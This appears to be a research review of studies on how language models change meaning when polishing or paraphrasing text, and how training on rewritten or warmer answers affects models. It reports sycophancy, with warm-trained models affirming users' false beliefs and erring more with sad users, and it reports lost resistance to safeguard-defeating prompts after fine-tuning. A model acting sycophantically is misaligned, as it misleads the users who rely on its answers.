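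There is only indirect evidence for those requests. Wu and colleagues had 11 open models judge whether a table or figure supported each claim, once with the genuine evidence and once with an altered version that refuted the claim. They had each model answer ten times and measured its confidence as the share of "supported" answers. Even when the evidence refuted the claim, rewriting the claim more cautiously raised confidence by 2 to 9 percentage points in all 11 models, probably because a vaguer claim is harder to refute. Correcting grammar changed confidence by less than 3 points, usually no more than expected by chance. Accuracy rarely changed under any request.

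Between 3% and 12% of verdicts flipped after grammar correction. Some would have flipped anyway, because the models do not always give the same answer twice, and the study has no count of flips for unaltered claims. A verdict can also stay the same when the meaning changes. For example, a table that shows 46.6% supports both "46.6%" and "approximately 46.6%". The test is better at detecting exaggeration. One paper reported that a model "excelled in Writing", and the rewrite for reviewers said it "attains peak performance on writing tasks". The checking model rated the original claim as supported in nine of ten runs and the rewrite in none.

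### When the request is only for grammar or polish

A March 2026 study by Abdulhai and colleagues is the best-known evidence that a chatbot asked to correct grammar can change a text's argument. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised 86 essays. The researchers report that the models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they give examples and no count.

When told to make only necessary corrections, the models used 40–87% more adjectives than the drafts and 31–56% fewer pronouns. Students who revised their own essays usually changed the share of any word class by less than 5%. However, the models also received expert comments, some of which were about claims and evidence. The result therefore shows that asking for minimal edits does not keep a model's edits small when the same prompt contains other advice. It is weaker evidence about prompts that ask only for grammar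 corrections.

Liao and colleagues ran a cleaner test in autumn 2026. They took 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, listed the 482 claims in them and asked six models to polish each paragraph. Another language model then checked what happened to each claim. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 3% of the claims, GPT-6-astra 9% and GPT-4o 11%, by making them more tentative or limiting them to the tested settings. The models almost never retracted a claim. In a parallel run with three of these models, polishing removed at most 1% of claims.

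An answer usually contains more than one claim. If an answer contains three, and each independently has a 3–11% chance of being softened, about 9–30% of such answers will contain at least one softened claim. Liao and colleagues also had a label for claims that became stronger but did not publish its rate, so the total share of altered claims must be higher.

Specialists in grammar correction call this problem overcorrection. They distinguish minimal edits, which fix only clear errors, from fluency edits, which also improve sentences that were already correct. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) attributes overcorrection to models being trained to produce probable text, which makes them tend towards fluent phrasing even when nobody asked for it.

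One partial remedy, described in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), is to have a model correct the same sentence several times and keep only the edits that most versions share. This raised scores on a measure that penalizes needless edits more heavily than missed errors, and made the results depend less on the wording of the prompt. Another, proposed in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), is to name the permitted types of error in the prompt and correct sentences in batches. Both methods aim to match minimal corrections, which is not quite the same as preserving meaning, but a model that leaves correct words alone has fewer chances to delete qualifiers such as "probably".

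### Stronger and broader claims

Paraphrasing gives a model more freedom than fixing grammar does, and it changes the certainty of a text much more often. In 2026, Belem and colleagues tested five models on 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 single sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge or similar marker. When the models paraphrased the scientific findings, the expressed certainty changed in 37.5% of cases for GPT-5.4-nano and 64% for Llama 3.3 (70B). For the radiology sentences, the range was 24–38%. Rewriting a finding as newspaper copy raised the rate to about 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

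Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, made these judgements by comparing the two texts without knowing which was the original. Its ratings followed the average of 129 human annotators more closely than a typical annotator's did, but the humans agreed only weakly with one another, so any single judgement is open to dispute. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and this overall pattern is harder to dismiss because random errors by the judge would fall equally in both directions. The least certain sentences were the most likely to be made more certain. In the scientific tasks, four of the five models raised the certainty of 50–75% of them.

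A summary can also inflate a claim by broadening it, without making it sound more certain. For example, "the drug lowers blood sugar" covers far more people than "the drug lowered blood sugar in these patients", though both are stated with equal confidence. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this change in 4,900 summaries by 10 models. They counted a summary as overgeneralized if it contained a broad conclusion and the source contained none. A conclusion could be broad because it left out the quantity or group that limited a finding, put a past result in the present tense or turned a description into a recommendation. In one source, weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes on specified treatments. Llama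 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

Peters and Chin-Yee also tried prompting models not to introduce any inaccuracies. On 100 medical abstracts, this made the results worse for every recent model they tried it on except Claude.

| Model | Overgeneralized, plain request | Overgeneralized, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |
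| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 71% | 73% |

These figures include changes of tense that many readers would not notice. They also come from summaries, which have to leave something out, whereas a polished answer does not. But compression does not fully explain the broad conclusions, because when experts summarized 100 full medical articles for a journal, their summaries were no more likely to contain such conclusions than the articles were. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a possible reason. Language models rated sweeping scientific statements more highly than either laypeople or scientists did, and ChatGPT-5, unlike the human respondents, preferred them for reporting results.

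Published writing shows a similar change. According to *SciZoom* (2026), the frequency of hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words after chatbots came into use, while that of assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed level. Chatbot editing would produce that pattern, but a comparison of two periods can't establish the cause.

More specific instructions help somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told their models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty of the original, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and increases became about as common as decreases. A model fine-tuned on such text would be less likely to learn general overconfidence, but at a similar rate, about 40% of the individual answers would still express the wrong degree of certainty.

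Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, has given contradictory results. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion fell by 76% at temperature zero. Belem and colleagues found that certainty changed more often at temperature zero, mostly by increasing.

### Editing the same text again

Builders often run several passes, such as one to fix grammar, one to adjust the tone and one to shorten. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how damage accumulates over up to 20 edits in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including recipes, ledgers and subtitles, and wrote pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. A model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original,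 so any difference in content is an error. A program for each field compared the contents and ignored harmless changes, such as 200 grams becoming 0.2 kilograms.

| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | Content intact after 20 edits | Runs with a severe error in the first 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 60.5% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 13.7% |
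| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 6.5% |

Severe errors, meaning losses of at least 10 points in one round trip, caused at least 80% of the total damage in every model. Many other round trips were nearly perfect, so anyone who inspects a small sample will mostly see good text and may miss the severe errors. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly kept it but introduced mistakes, which are harder to spot by comparing lengths.

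Splitting and merging a ledger is much harder than polishing a paragraph, and Laban and colleagues found that edits which reorganize a whole document did more harm than local ones. When the task is only to polish, errors may not build up. Liao and colleagues had three models polish the same paragraphs three times. GPT-6-astra had softened 6% of claims after the first round and 7% after the third, and the figures for the other two models changed about as little between rounds. This is probably because a model makes few further changes once a text has the phrasing it tends to produce.

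In the experiment by Belem and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences from radiology reports more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, by contrast, nearly all the change came in the first round. The radiology sentences had about three times as many markers of uncertainty per hundred words, so there were still some left to remove in each round. Informal advice can be just as full of hedges: "prob undervoltage, get the 3A supply, might be the cable tho" has two in 11 words.

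Repeated rewriting can also gradually remove specific details. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), hospital notes were rephrased over five rounds, and new prediction models were trained on the output of each round. Predictions of whether a patient would return to hospital stayed stable, but the assignment of diagnosis codes, which depends on fine clinical detail, got steadily worse. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found a similar gradual drift when models translated English text into other languages and back, and tighter prompts reduced it.

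By contrast, *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) reports fewer syntax errors after a second pass. The project rewrote computer code first for style and then for content. In a sample of 100,000 programs, 0.73% had syntax errors after the first stage and 0.46% after the second. But a later pass can repair a syntax error from the code alone, whereas if "undervoltage is probably the cause" has become "undervoltage is the cause", it can't reliably restore the "probably" without the original. The project used two stages because Llama 3.3 (70B) often followed only some of the instructions when it received them all at once. Combining grammar, tone and layout in one prompt risks the same problem, but separating them gives the model more chances to change the meaning. Comparing each new version with the original, rather than with the previous version, at least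 keeps small changes from adding up unnoticed.

### Whether newer models change less

Newer models handle difficult edits far better. In tests by Laban and colleagues, the share of content still intact after 20 edits rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, a model 16 months newer. There is also encouraging evidence about outright errors in short texts, though it comes from question answering rather than editing. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers to questions about research papers, while their smaller versions made a few. With 75 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The larger models also omitted more than the smaller ones.

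Changes in the strength of claims have not declined in the same way. On the same 100 medical abstracts, Peters and Chin-Yee found that summaries with broad conclusions outnumbered abstracts with them by 14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30 for GPT-4 Turbo, 45 for ChatGPT-4o and 21 for ChatGPT-4.5. Belem and colleagues compared small and large models and found that the larger ones did better in some model families but not in others. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, altered certainty in 27.4% of radiology paraphrases, compared with 29.1% for the much smaller Haiku 4.5. When simply asked to polish text, the GPT models tested by Liao and colleagues softened 8–11% of claims, with little difference between old and new models.

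When asked to do more than polish a text, newer GPT models change its claims more than older ones do. Asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-4o softened 18% of the authors' claims and retracted 0.2%, while GPT-6-astra softened 33% and retracted 6%. Many of these changes may be improvements. Two doctoral students checked a set of GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers, and of 18 that both considered retractions, they agreed that 13 were justified and one was unnecessary. A justified retraction makes the text less faithful to the original but more correct. Someone building a fine-tuning dataset might welcome that in an answer about voltages, but would need a person who knows the subject to tell a correction from a needless doubt.

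### From essays and documents to short answers

The tests cover some of the faults that a rewritten pair can have much better than others.

| Fault in a rewritten pair | Closest measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added content | *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* | No distortions in 75 answers by the two larger models |
| Omitted content | Liao and colleagues | 0–1% of claims dropped in one polish |
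| Certainty raised or lowered | Belem and colleagues | 24–64% of paraphrased sentences |
| Claim softened | Liao and colleagues | 3–11% of claims under polishing |
| Claim broadened | Peters and Chin-Yee | 14–71% of summaries by recent models |
| Comparison or conclusion reversed | Abdulhai and colleagues | Examples only |
| Question changed | None | |
| Error in the source made to look authoritative | None | |

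The last two rows are empty because these tests, like those on simplification, mostly compared a single text with its source.

After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% of those of about 10,000. Most answers are shorter than either, and a builder usually edits them only once or twice, so the figures for long documents are a poor guide to a typical polishing run. The overgeneralization rates for summaries are probably also too high for such a run, unless the builder asks for shorter answers.

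Chatbots still change hedges when the text is short. Belem and colleagues found that certainty changed more often in single sentences than in whole abstracts, where 15–25% of claims changed, although they had to use a different method to match claims in the longer texts. Rewriting may also change the meaning of rough answers more than that of the published paragraphs Liao and colleagues used. Those paragraphs had been peer reviewed and needed little correction. When a forum reply is full of abbreviations, the chatbot has to replace most of the words, which is closer to paraphrasing.

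A 2026 model asked only to polish answers will probably change the strength of some claim in anywhere from a few per cent to about a third of them, and invent or reverse a fact in a much smaller share. WebInstruct's 10% came from older models doing a harder task. Changes in claim strength are more likely to be in the upper part of that range if the originals are informal and heavily hedged, or if the prompt also asks for caution, persuasion or accuracy.

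## Experiments that train on rewritten and on original answers

A rewritten answer can be less faithful than the original and still be better training material. To test this, researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on the same questions, one with the original answers and one with rewritten answers, then give both copies the same tests. Most of these experiments used small open models, and many used mathematics problems, where a program can check the final number. The experiments measure the effect of a whole dataset, so they can't show which pairs helped or hurt.

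### A layout for each kind of request

*Reformatted Alignment* (2024) describes ReAlign, a method that changes only the answers in question-answer pairs. The researchers divided requests into 46 types, such as writing an email, explaining code or solving a maths puzzle, and wrote a description of a good layout for each type by hand. The answer to a maths puzzle should open with a brief analysis, continue with a step-by-step solution and an explanation, and end with the result and a conclusion.

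A classifier that was correct on 78% of its test questions then assigned each question to a type. For five types that depend on facts, such as open questions and requests to verify a claim, a program searched Google for the question and kept up to five snippets as evidence. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) received the question, the original answer, the layout and any evidence, and rewrote the answer. In the general datasets, ChatGPT first decided whether the layout suited the request, and kept the original answer if the layout was unsuitable. Simple filters restored the original answer where a rewrite had obviously failed.

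Only 16–30% of the answers in the three general datasets therefore changed by more than a fifth of their words. In the two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), ChatGPT rewrote every answer.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | GSM8K | GSM8K | 46.77% | 56.63% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | MATH | GSM8K | 14.48% | 25.17% |
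| LLaMA-2-13B | MATH | MATH | 6.14% | 7.14% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | GSM8K | 57.62% | 62.47% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | GSM8K | 28.35% | 38.21% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | MATH | 13.18% | 15.30% |

With more than 1,000 test problems in GSM8K, a gain of ten points is far too large to be luck in the choice of questions. (Elsewhere the paper gives different figures for Mistral trained and tested on GSM8K, 61.25% and 68.16%, but the rewritten answers come out ahead there too.)

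The gains in general conversation were much smaller. Training on the rewritten answers raised a combined score out of 10, mostly from LLM judges, by 0.06 to 0.27 points in all six pairings of a model with a general dataset. But in three of the six, the model got worse at answering a follow-up question. The largest drop was from 5.16 to 4.86, for LLaMA trained on the Open-Platypus dataset. ReAlign had rewritten only the first answer in a conversation, and the researchers acknowledge that this could hurt later answers.

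The researchers also tested how many rewritten answers the model needed. ReAlign changed about 30% of the answers in Alpaca, a general dataset of 52,000 pairs. Using rewritten answers for only 5% of the dataset and original answers for the rest gave 67% of the full gain in general conversation. The researchers conclude that a model learns style and format from few examples because it acquired the underlying knowledge earlier.

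The full gain on Alpaca was only 0.27 points, so 67% of it is about 0.18, and the result comes from one model and one dataset. If it holds more widely, a builder who mainly wants a consistent layout could rewrite a small part of the data and have a person read every rewritten pair. Five per cent of Alpaca is 2,600 pairs, fewer than Chowdhury and colleagues read by hand for their smart-home dataset.

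### What the layout adds

Some of ReAlign's benefit came from the search evidence. Rewriting Open-Platypus without this evidence gave LLaMA a general score of 6.18, the same as with the original answers, compared with 6.24 when the evidence was included. A factuality score from GPT-4, again out of 10, was 5.1 for the original answers, 5.3 for rewriting alone and 5.5 for rewriting with evidence. These differences are small but consistent with new information helping. An answer that contains search results may be more correct than the original, but it is no longer faithful to the original, and a reviewer would have to check the additions against the search results.

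Length is another possible explanation. The average GSM8K answer grew from 131 to 328 tokens, and ChatGPT wrote two versions of each answer, from which the researchers kept the longer one. Longer answers have room for more reasoning steps, which also made the WebInstruct results harder to interpret. To separate these effects, the researchers had ChatGPT write step-by-step explanations without the layout.

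| GSM8K training answers | Average tokens | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 131 | 46.77% | 61.25% |
| Explanation without the layout | 342 | 48.60% | 53.37% |
| ReAlign | 328 | 56.63% | 68.16% |

The explanations were the longest answers, yet they barely helped LLaMA and made Mistral worse, so length alone can't explain the gain. The comparison doesn't prove that the layout was responsible, because the two prompts may have produced different reasoning or different numbers of mistakes. The marking program also took the last number in each response as the answer, which may have favoured a layout that ends with the result. For LLaMA trained and tested on MATH, the plain explanations did slightly better than ReAlign, at 7.30% against 7.14%.

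Small changes to the layout affected Mistral more than LLaMA. Separating calculations from the surrounding text lowered Mistral's GSM8K score by six points and LLaMA's by one. The researchers conclude that layouts people find natural work best, although LLaMA scored slightly higher when the equations carried special marks, which the researchers consider unnatural.

### Models that rewrite their own training answers

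A model can rewrite its own training answers without a stronger chatbot. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave the model they were going to fine-tune each question and its original answer, and told it to write its own response using that answer as a guide. For mathematics problems, a program compared the final answers in the two versions and restored the original if they differed.

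Yang and colleagues rewrote the answers mainly to reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of other abilities during fine-tuning. They reasoned that training on answers close to what the model would have written itself changes its weights less, and so does less harm to what it already does well.

Llama-2-7B-chat gained little on the task it was training for when it trained on answers it had rewritten itself. It scored 34.4% on GSM8K after training on its own versions and 31.9% after training on the originals. On writing program code, it scored 18.3% with its own versions and 18.9% with the originals, a difference of one problem out of 164.

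The effect on other abilities was much larger. Before fine-tuning, the model gave safe responses to 89% of harmful requests accompanied by text designed to defeat its safeguards. Training on the original GSM8K answers reduced this to 55%, while training on its own rewrites of them reduced it to 66%. With Dolly, a general dataset of instructions and answers, the figures were 27% and 73%. Neither dataset is about harmful requests, so a builder who tested only the intended task would miss this loss.

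Later experiments suggest that the protection has a drawback. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 50,000 mathematics pairs and measured their average scores in mathematics and on general tests.

| Model and test | Before training | Original answers | Self-rewritten answers | Answers from a trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, maths | 12.4 | 15.4 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
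| Llama-3.2-1B, general | 27.3 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, maths | 18.9 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general | 45.2 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 10.6 | 15.4 | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, general | 40.5 | 32.8 | 35.4 | 37.6 |

Self-rewriting reduced the forgetting but lost between a third and two thirds of the improvement in mathematics. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a model writes differently when it is given the original answer than when it is given only the question, so the rewritten text is less natural to the model than it looks.

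They therefore used reinforcement learning to train a rewriter, which takes far more work than prompting a chatbot to rewrite text. A rewrite earned a reward only if its final answer was right and another language model judged the reasoning sound. The reward was larger if the original model gave the text a high probability based on the question alone, and if the text differed from other rewrites of the same answer. When a rewrite failed the check, they used the original answer in the training data instead. Training on the resulting data improved mathematics nearly as much as training on the original answers did, or more in Mistral's case, and caused less forgetting than self-rewriting.

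Outside mathematics, self-rewriting may make hardly any difference. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *RAFT* on three small models, with questions from five fields, including business, law and science. Average accuracy went from 12.8% to 13.1%, from 15.1% to 14.5% and from 17.1% to 17.4%. The original answers already came from a language model, which had extracted question-answer pairs from documents, so rewriting them in a model's wording may have had little benefit.

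Li and colleagues then had another model merge each original answer with its rewrite. Accuracy rose in all three fields in which they tested these merged answers on their own: from 12.8% to 13.7% in law and government, from 8.3% to 10.0% in science and from 13.1% to 14.8% in culture. But the percentages are consistent with tests of only about 60 to 120 questions, so each gain is probably just one more correct answer.

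*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that gets some of the same benefit without rewriting anything. A second copy of the model receives the question and the original answer, and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position in the answer. The model in training receives only the question and the answer so far, and learns to match those probabilities.

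If an answer contains "probably" where "likely" would do as well, ordinary fine-tuning lowers the probability of "likely", whereas Zhu and colleagues' method can leave it with some probability. Averaged over four tasks, their method scored 0.6 to 1.8 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on each of four models, and it usually caused slightly less forgetting. The method requires changes to the training software and does not correct errors in the original answers. But it creates no new text, so nobody has to check whether a rewriter dropped a hedge or invented a detail.

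### Why a model's wording is easier to learn

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, tested whether models learn more from wording they already find probable. They measured this by perplexity, which follows from the training loss:

perplexity = exp(loss ÷ number of answer tokens)

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Before any fine-tuning, answers written by GPT-4, Claude 3.5 or the small models themselves had much lower perplexity than answers written by people.

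To separate wording from content, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each question and then paraphrase its answer. They put the version with lower perplexity in one training set and the other version in a second set. Mistral-7B scored 30.3% on algebra problems after training on the low-perplexity set and 23.1% after the other. On GSM8K, it scored 60.0% and 54.7%. On commonsense questions, Llama 2 scored about 65% with either set. The comparison isolates wording only if paraphrasing kept the meaning. If it introduced mistakes, as it did in tests by Belem and colleagues, wrong answers could account for some of the gap.

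Ren and colleagues also ran a comparison closer to what a dataset builder does. They had GPT-4 rewrite human answers in its own step-by-step style, then trained on 1,000 of the rewritten answers.

| Training and test set | Model | Human answers | Human answers rewritten by GPT-4 | GPT-4's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B | 43.4% | 50.6% | 59.7% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 36.4% | 39.6% | 42.8% |
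| Algebra | Mistral-7B | 20.6% | 22.3% | 30.2% |
| Algebra | Llama 2 13B | 12.6% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Common sense | Mistral-7B | 68.0% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| Common sense | Llama 2 13B | 63.1% | 66.0% | 65.6% |

Training on rewrites helped in four of the six cases, but training on GPT-4's own answers worked better than training on the rewrites in five. GPT-4's answers were also shorter, averaging 180 tokens on GSM8K compared with 315 for the rewrites, which is further evidence against length as the main cause. Ren and colleagues suspect that unnecessary detail can complicate a model's reasoning.

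They got similar results with even shorter answers. Each small model first attempted the problems, and GPT-4 then corrected the mistakes while changing as little as possible. After training on these corrected attempts, Mistral scored 31.4% on algebra, slightly above the 30.2% it reached with GPT-4's own answers. On GSM8K it scored 56.2%, slightly below its result with GPT-4's answers.

Using fresh answers is an option only when the chatbot's training covered the subject. GPT-4 can solve a school algebra problem without help, but it has to be given a company's refund rules or the fix for one customer's printer. A builder who fine-tunes a model to teach it such material has to keep the original content and accept the smaller, less certain gain from rewriting.

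Ren and colleagues also had Mistral-7B itself rewrite the human answers, and used a program to check the final answers in the rewrites. Only 73.7% of the GSM8K rewrites and 24% of the algebra rewrites passed, even though the prompt included the correct solution. Training on the GSM8K rewrites that passed still gave 51.0% accuracy, compared with 43.4% for the full set of human answers. In algebra, training on the 240 rewrites that passed gave 19.6%, compared with 17.4% for the human answers to the same questions.

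Much of the evidence that rewriting helps comes from mathematics datasets that had passed an answer check. Someone who uses the same kind of prompt on support tickets can't run that check, because a reply such as "prob undervoltage, get the 3A supply" has no final number to compare. This limitation remains even though today's chatbots would rewrite school algebra far more reliably than Mistral-7B did.

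### Good sources and poor ones

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) studies rewriting as a defence against people who plant harmful examples in training data. To test whether rewriting damages ordinary data, Halloran and Bhatt used LIMA, a carefully curated dataset of general instructions. An open model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) rewrote the dataset in four ways. One prompt asked for a paraphrase, two gave different safety instructions, and the fourth combined a safety instruction with similar harmless examples.

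They fine-tuned four models on the original dataset and on each rewritten version, then ran seven standard tests. Of the 16 comparisons, 13 favoured the rewritten data on average, one showed no change and two showed a loss. Both losses were on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one of the safety prompts lowered scores by 0.8% on average and paraphrasing lowered them by 0.2%. Only two of the four methods therefore avoided an average loss on every model. The largest gain was 8.1%, for Qwen2.5-7B. (These are percentages of the original scores, not points.)

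The result is reassuring about general ability, but most of the seven tests are multiple choice, so they would not show whether a model had begun to write with too much certainty. Halloran and Bhatt also rewrote whole training examples, so the questions may have changed along with the answers.

The LIMA data was already good, and rewriting may help rough data less. The clearest comparison of good and poor sources comes from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from general text, so it applies to question-answer pairs only by analogy. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026) selected two collections of Portuguese web pages, one that scored high for educational or scientific quality and one that scored low. They had a chatbot rewrite each page in simple, encyclopaedic, technical, and question-and-answer styles. They then continued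 training two models on each collection, with and without the rewritten versions.

For the model with 7 billion parameters, rewriting added 3.4 points on a 100-point scale when the source pages were good, but only 0.5 when they were poor. The model scored up to 38.5 when trained on good pages without rewriting and 35.8 when trained on rewritten poor pages, so choosing better sources helped more than rewriting poor ones. This was not true of a model with 1.1 billion parameters, which did as well with unedited poor pages as with rewritten good ones.

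Almeida and colleagues ran each condition once. Their rewritten collections also contained about four times as much distinct text as the unedited ones, so they repeated the unedited text four times in training to match the total. The extra distinct text probably explains part of the gain from rewriting good pages, but it doesn't explain why rewriting poor pages in the same way helped so little.

Rewriting the good pages also lowered scores on general-knowledge questions, from 48.2 without the rewritten versions to 44.8 with them. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the rewriter distorted some facts. The overall average still improved, so a builder who looked only at that would have missed the drop.

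### Judges that may reward polish

GSM8K and multiple-choice tests have fixed answers, so sounding polished does little to raise a model's score. An LLM judge, however, may give polished answers higher scores. If the rewriter adds headings and a confident conclusion to every answer, and the judge scores such answers higher, the trained model's score will rise even if its advice is no better.

In the ReAlign study, people and GPT-4 both compared the readability of answers from models trained with and without the rewriting, and people called more of the comparisons a tie. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 was responding to surface format while people read more carefully. The study's general conversation scores also came mostly from language models acting as judges, and the gains of 0.06 to 0.27 points out of 10 are small enough that a preference for tidy layout could explain them.

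The same doubt applies to a comparison in the self-distillation paper, which used GPT-4 as the judge. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-chat's answers were rated better than an older model's 66% of the time. This fell to 23% after training on the original GSM8K answers, but was 67% after training on self-rewritten ones. The GSM8K originals are terse, and a model trained on them may well answer everything tersely. The drop may reflect this brevity as much as any loss of ability. Terse answers would still be a fault of style in a product whose users want full ones.

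The evidence for improved factual accuracy is somewhat stronger, because people who compared ReAlign's answers with verified ones on 100 questions also found an improvement. The researchers attribute this to the search evidence, which a simple polishing prompt does not supply.

### Formal questions and informal users

Most of these experiments rewrote only the answers, and the test questions were usually similar in style to the training questions. The experiments therefore can't show how well a model performs when a builder also rewrites the training questions in formal language but users type informal ones, such as "pi keeps rebooting help".

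Pretraining data contains plenty of misspelt and abbreviated text, so much of what a model learns from polished questions probably carries over to informal ones. This is less likely when the polished questions contain details that users leave out. Training only on complete questions gives a model no examples of asking for a missing detail, such as which Raspberry Pi the user owns.

The closest evidence for keeping informal text comes from the Portuguese study. Training on the unedited low-quality pages gave the highest score of the four conditions on social media tasks, 46.3, although it gave the lowest score overall. Almeida and colleagues think this is because low-quality web pages contain writing in the style of social media. This evidence is weak because scores on these tasks were high in every condition and the result comes from single pretraining runs.

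A builder can test the risk of rewriting questions by setting aside a few hundred real questions before any rewriting and trying the trained model on them exactly as people typed them. Leaving the questions alone avoids the risk and keeps the gains from ReAlign or self-distillation, which changed only the answers.

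## Experiments on making answers warmer or colder

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), working at the Oxford Internet Institute, found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that models trained on warmer answers made more factual errors. Builders often ask a rewriter to make answers friendlier as well as tidier, expecting the trained model to keep its knowledge and change only in tone.

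### Warmer versions of 3,667 answers

Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to see the model as well-meaning, trustworthy, friendly and sociable. They took 1,617 conversations from about 100,000 that ChatGPT users had shared publicly, sampling equally from six kinds of exchange, such as factual questions, requests for advice and refusals. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 chatbot answers in the sample to be warmer.

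Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher included their rewriting prompt in an earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They told GPT-4o to preserve all factual details and technical accuracy, leave code and equations alone, and add little to the length. They also told it to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", offer reassurance, validate the user's feelings and use a relaxed, informal style.

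The researchers fine-tuned five models on the result: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. They compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions reworded as questions about a relative. The models answered in their own words and GPT-4o marked the answers. On a sample of 235, its marks matched one human rater's 90% of the time and another's 86% of the time.

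On questions asked plainly, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The increase was 8.6 points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The original models got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test, so the warm models made about 60% more errors. In one example from the earlier version, the warm GPT-4o was asked which war had the most casualties without US participation. It replied that it was special that the user felt comfortable sharing, then named the Second World War and added that the United States played a significant role in it.

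The researchers also added sentences about the user's mood, relationship with the chatbot or reasons for asking. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

Another set of questions included a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both the original and the warm models did worse on these, but the warm models made 11 points more errors. Only part of this gap is due to sycophancy, the tendency to affirm whatever the user believes. According to an earlier version of the paper, the warm models made 7.6 points more errors even when the user stated no belief, so the false belief widened the gap by about 3.4 points.

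### Why the abstract gives a higher range

The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 percentage points, which is higher than the average of 7.43 because the average is for plain questions, while the range describes the worse combinations of model and context. In the earlier version, Ibrahim and colleagues list each model's results under 18 conditions, averaged over the four tests. Four of the conditions show how much the models differed.

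| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

*Increase in error rate after warm training, in percentage points.*

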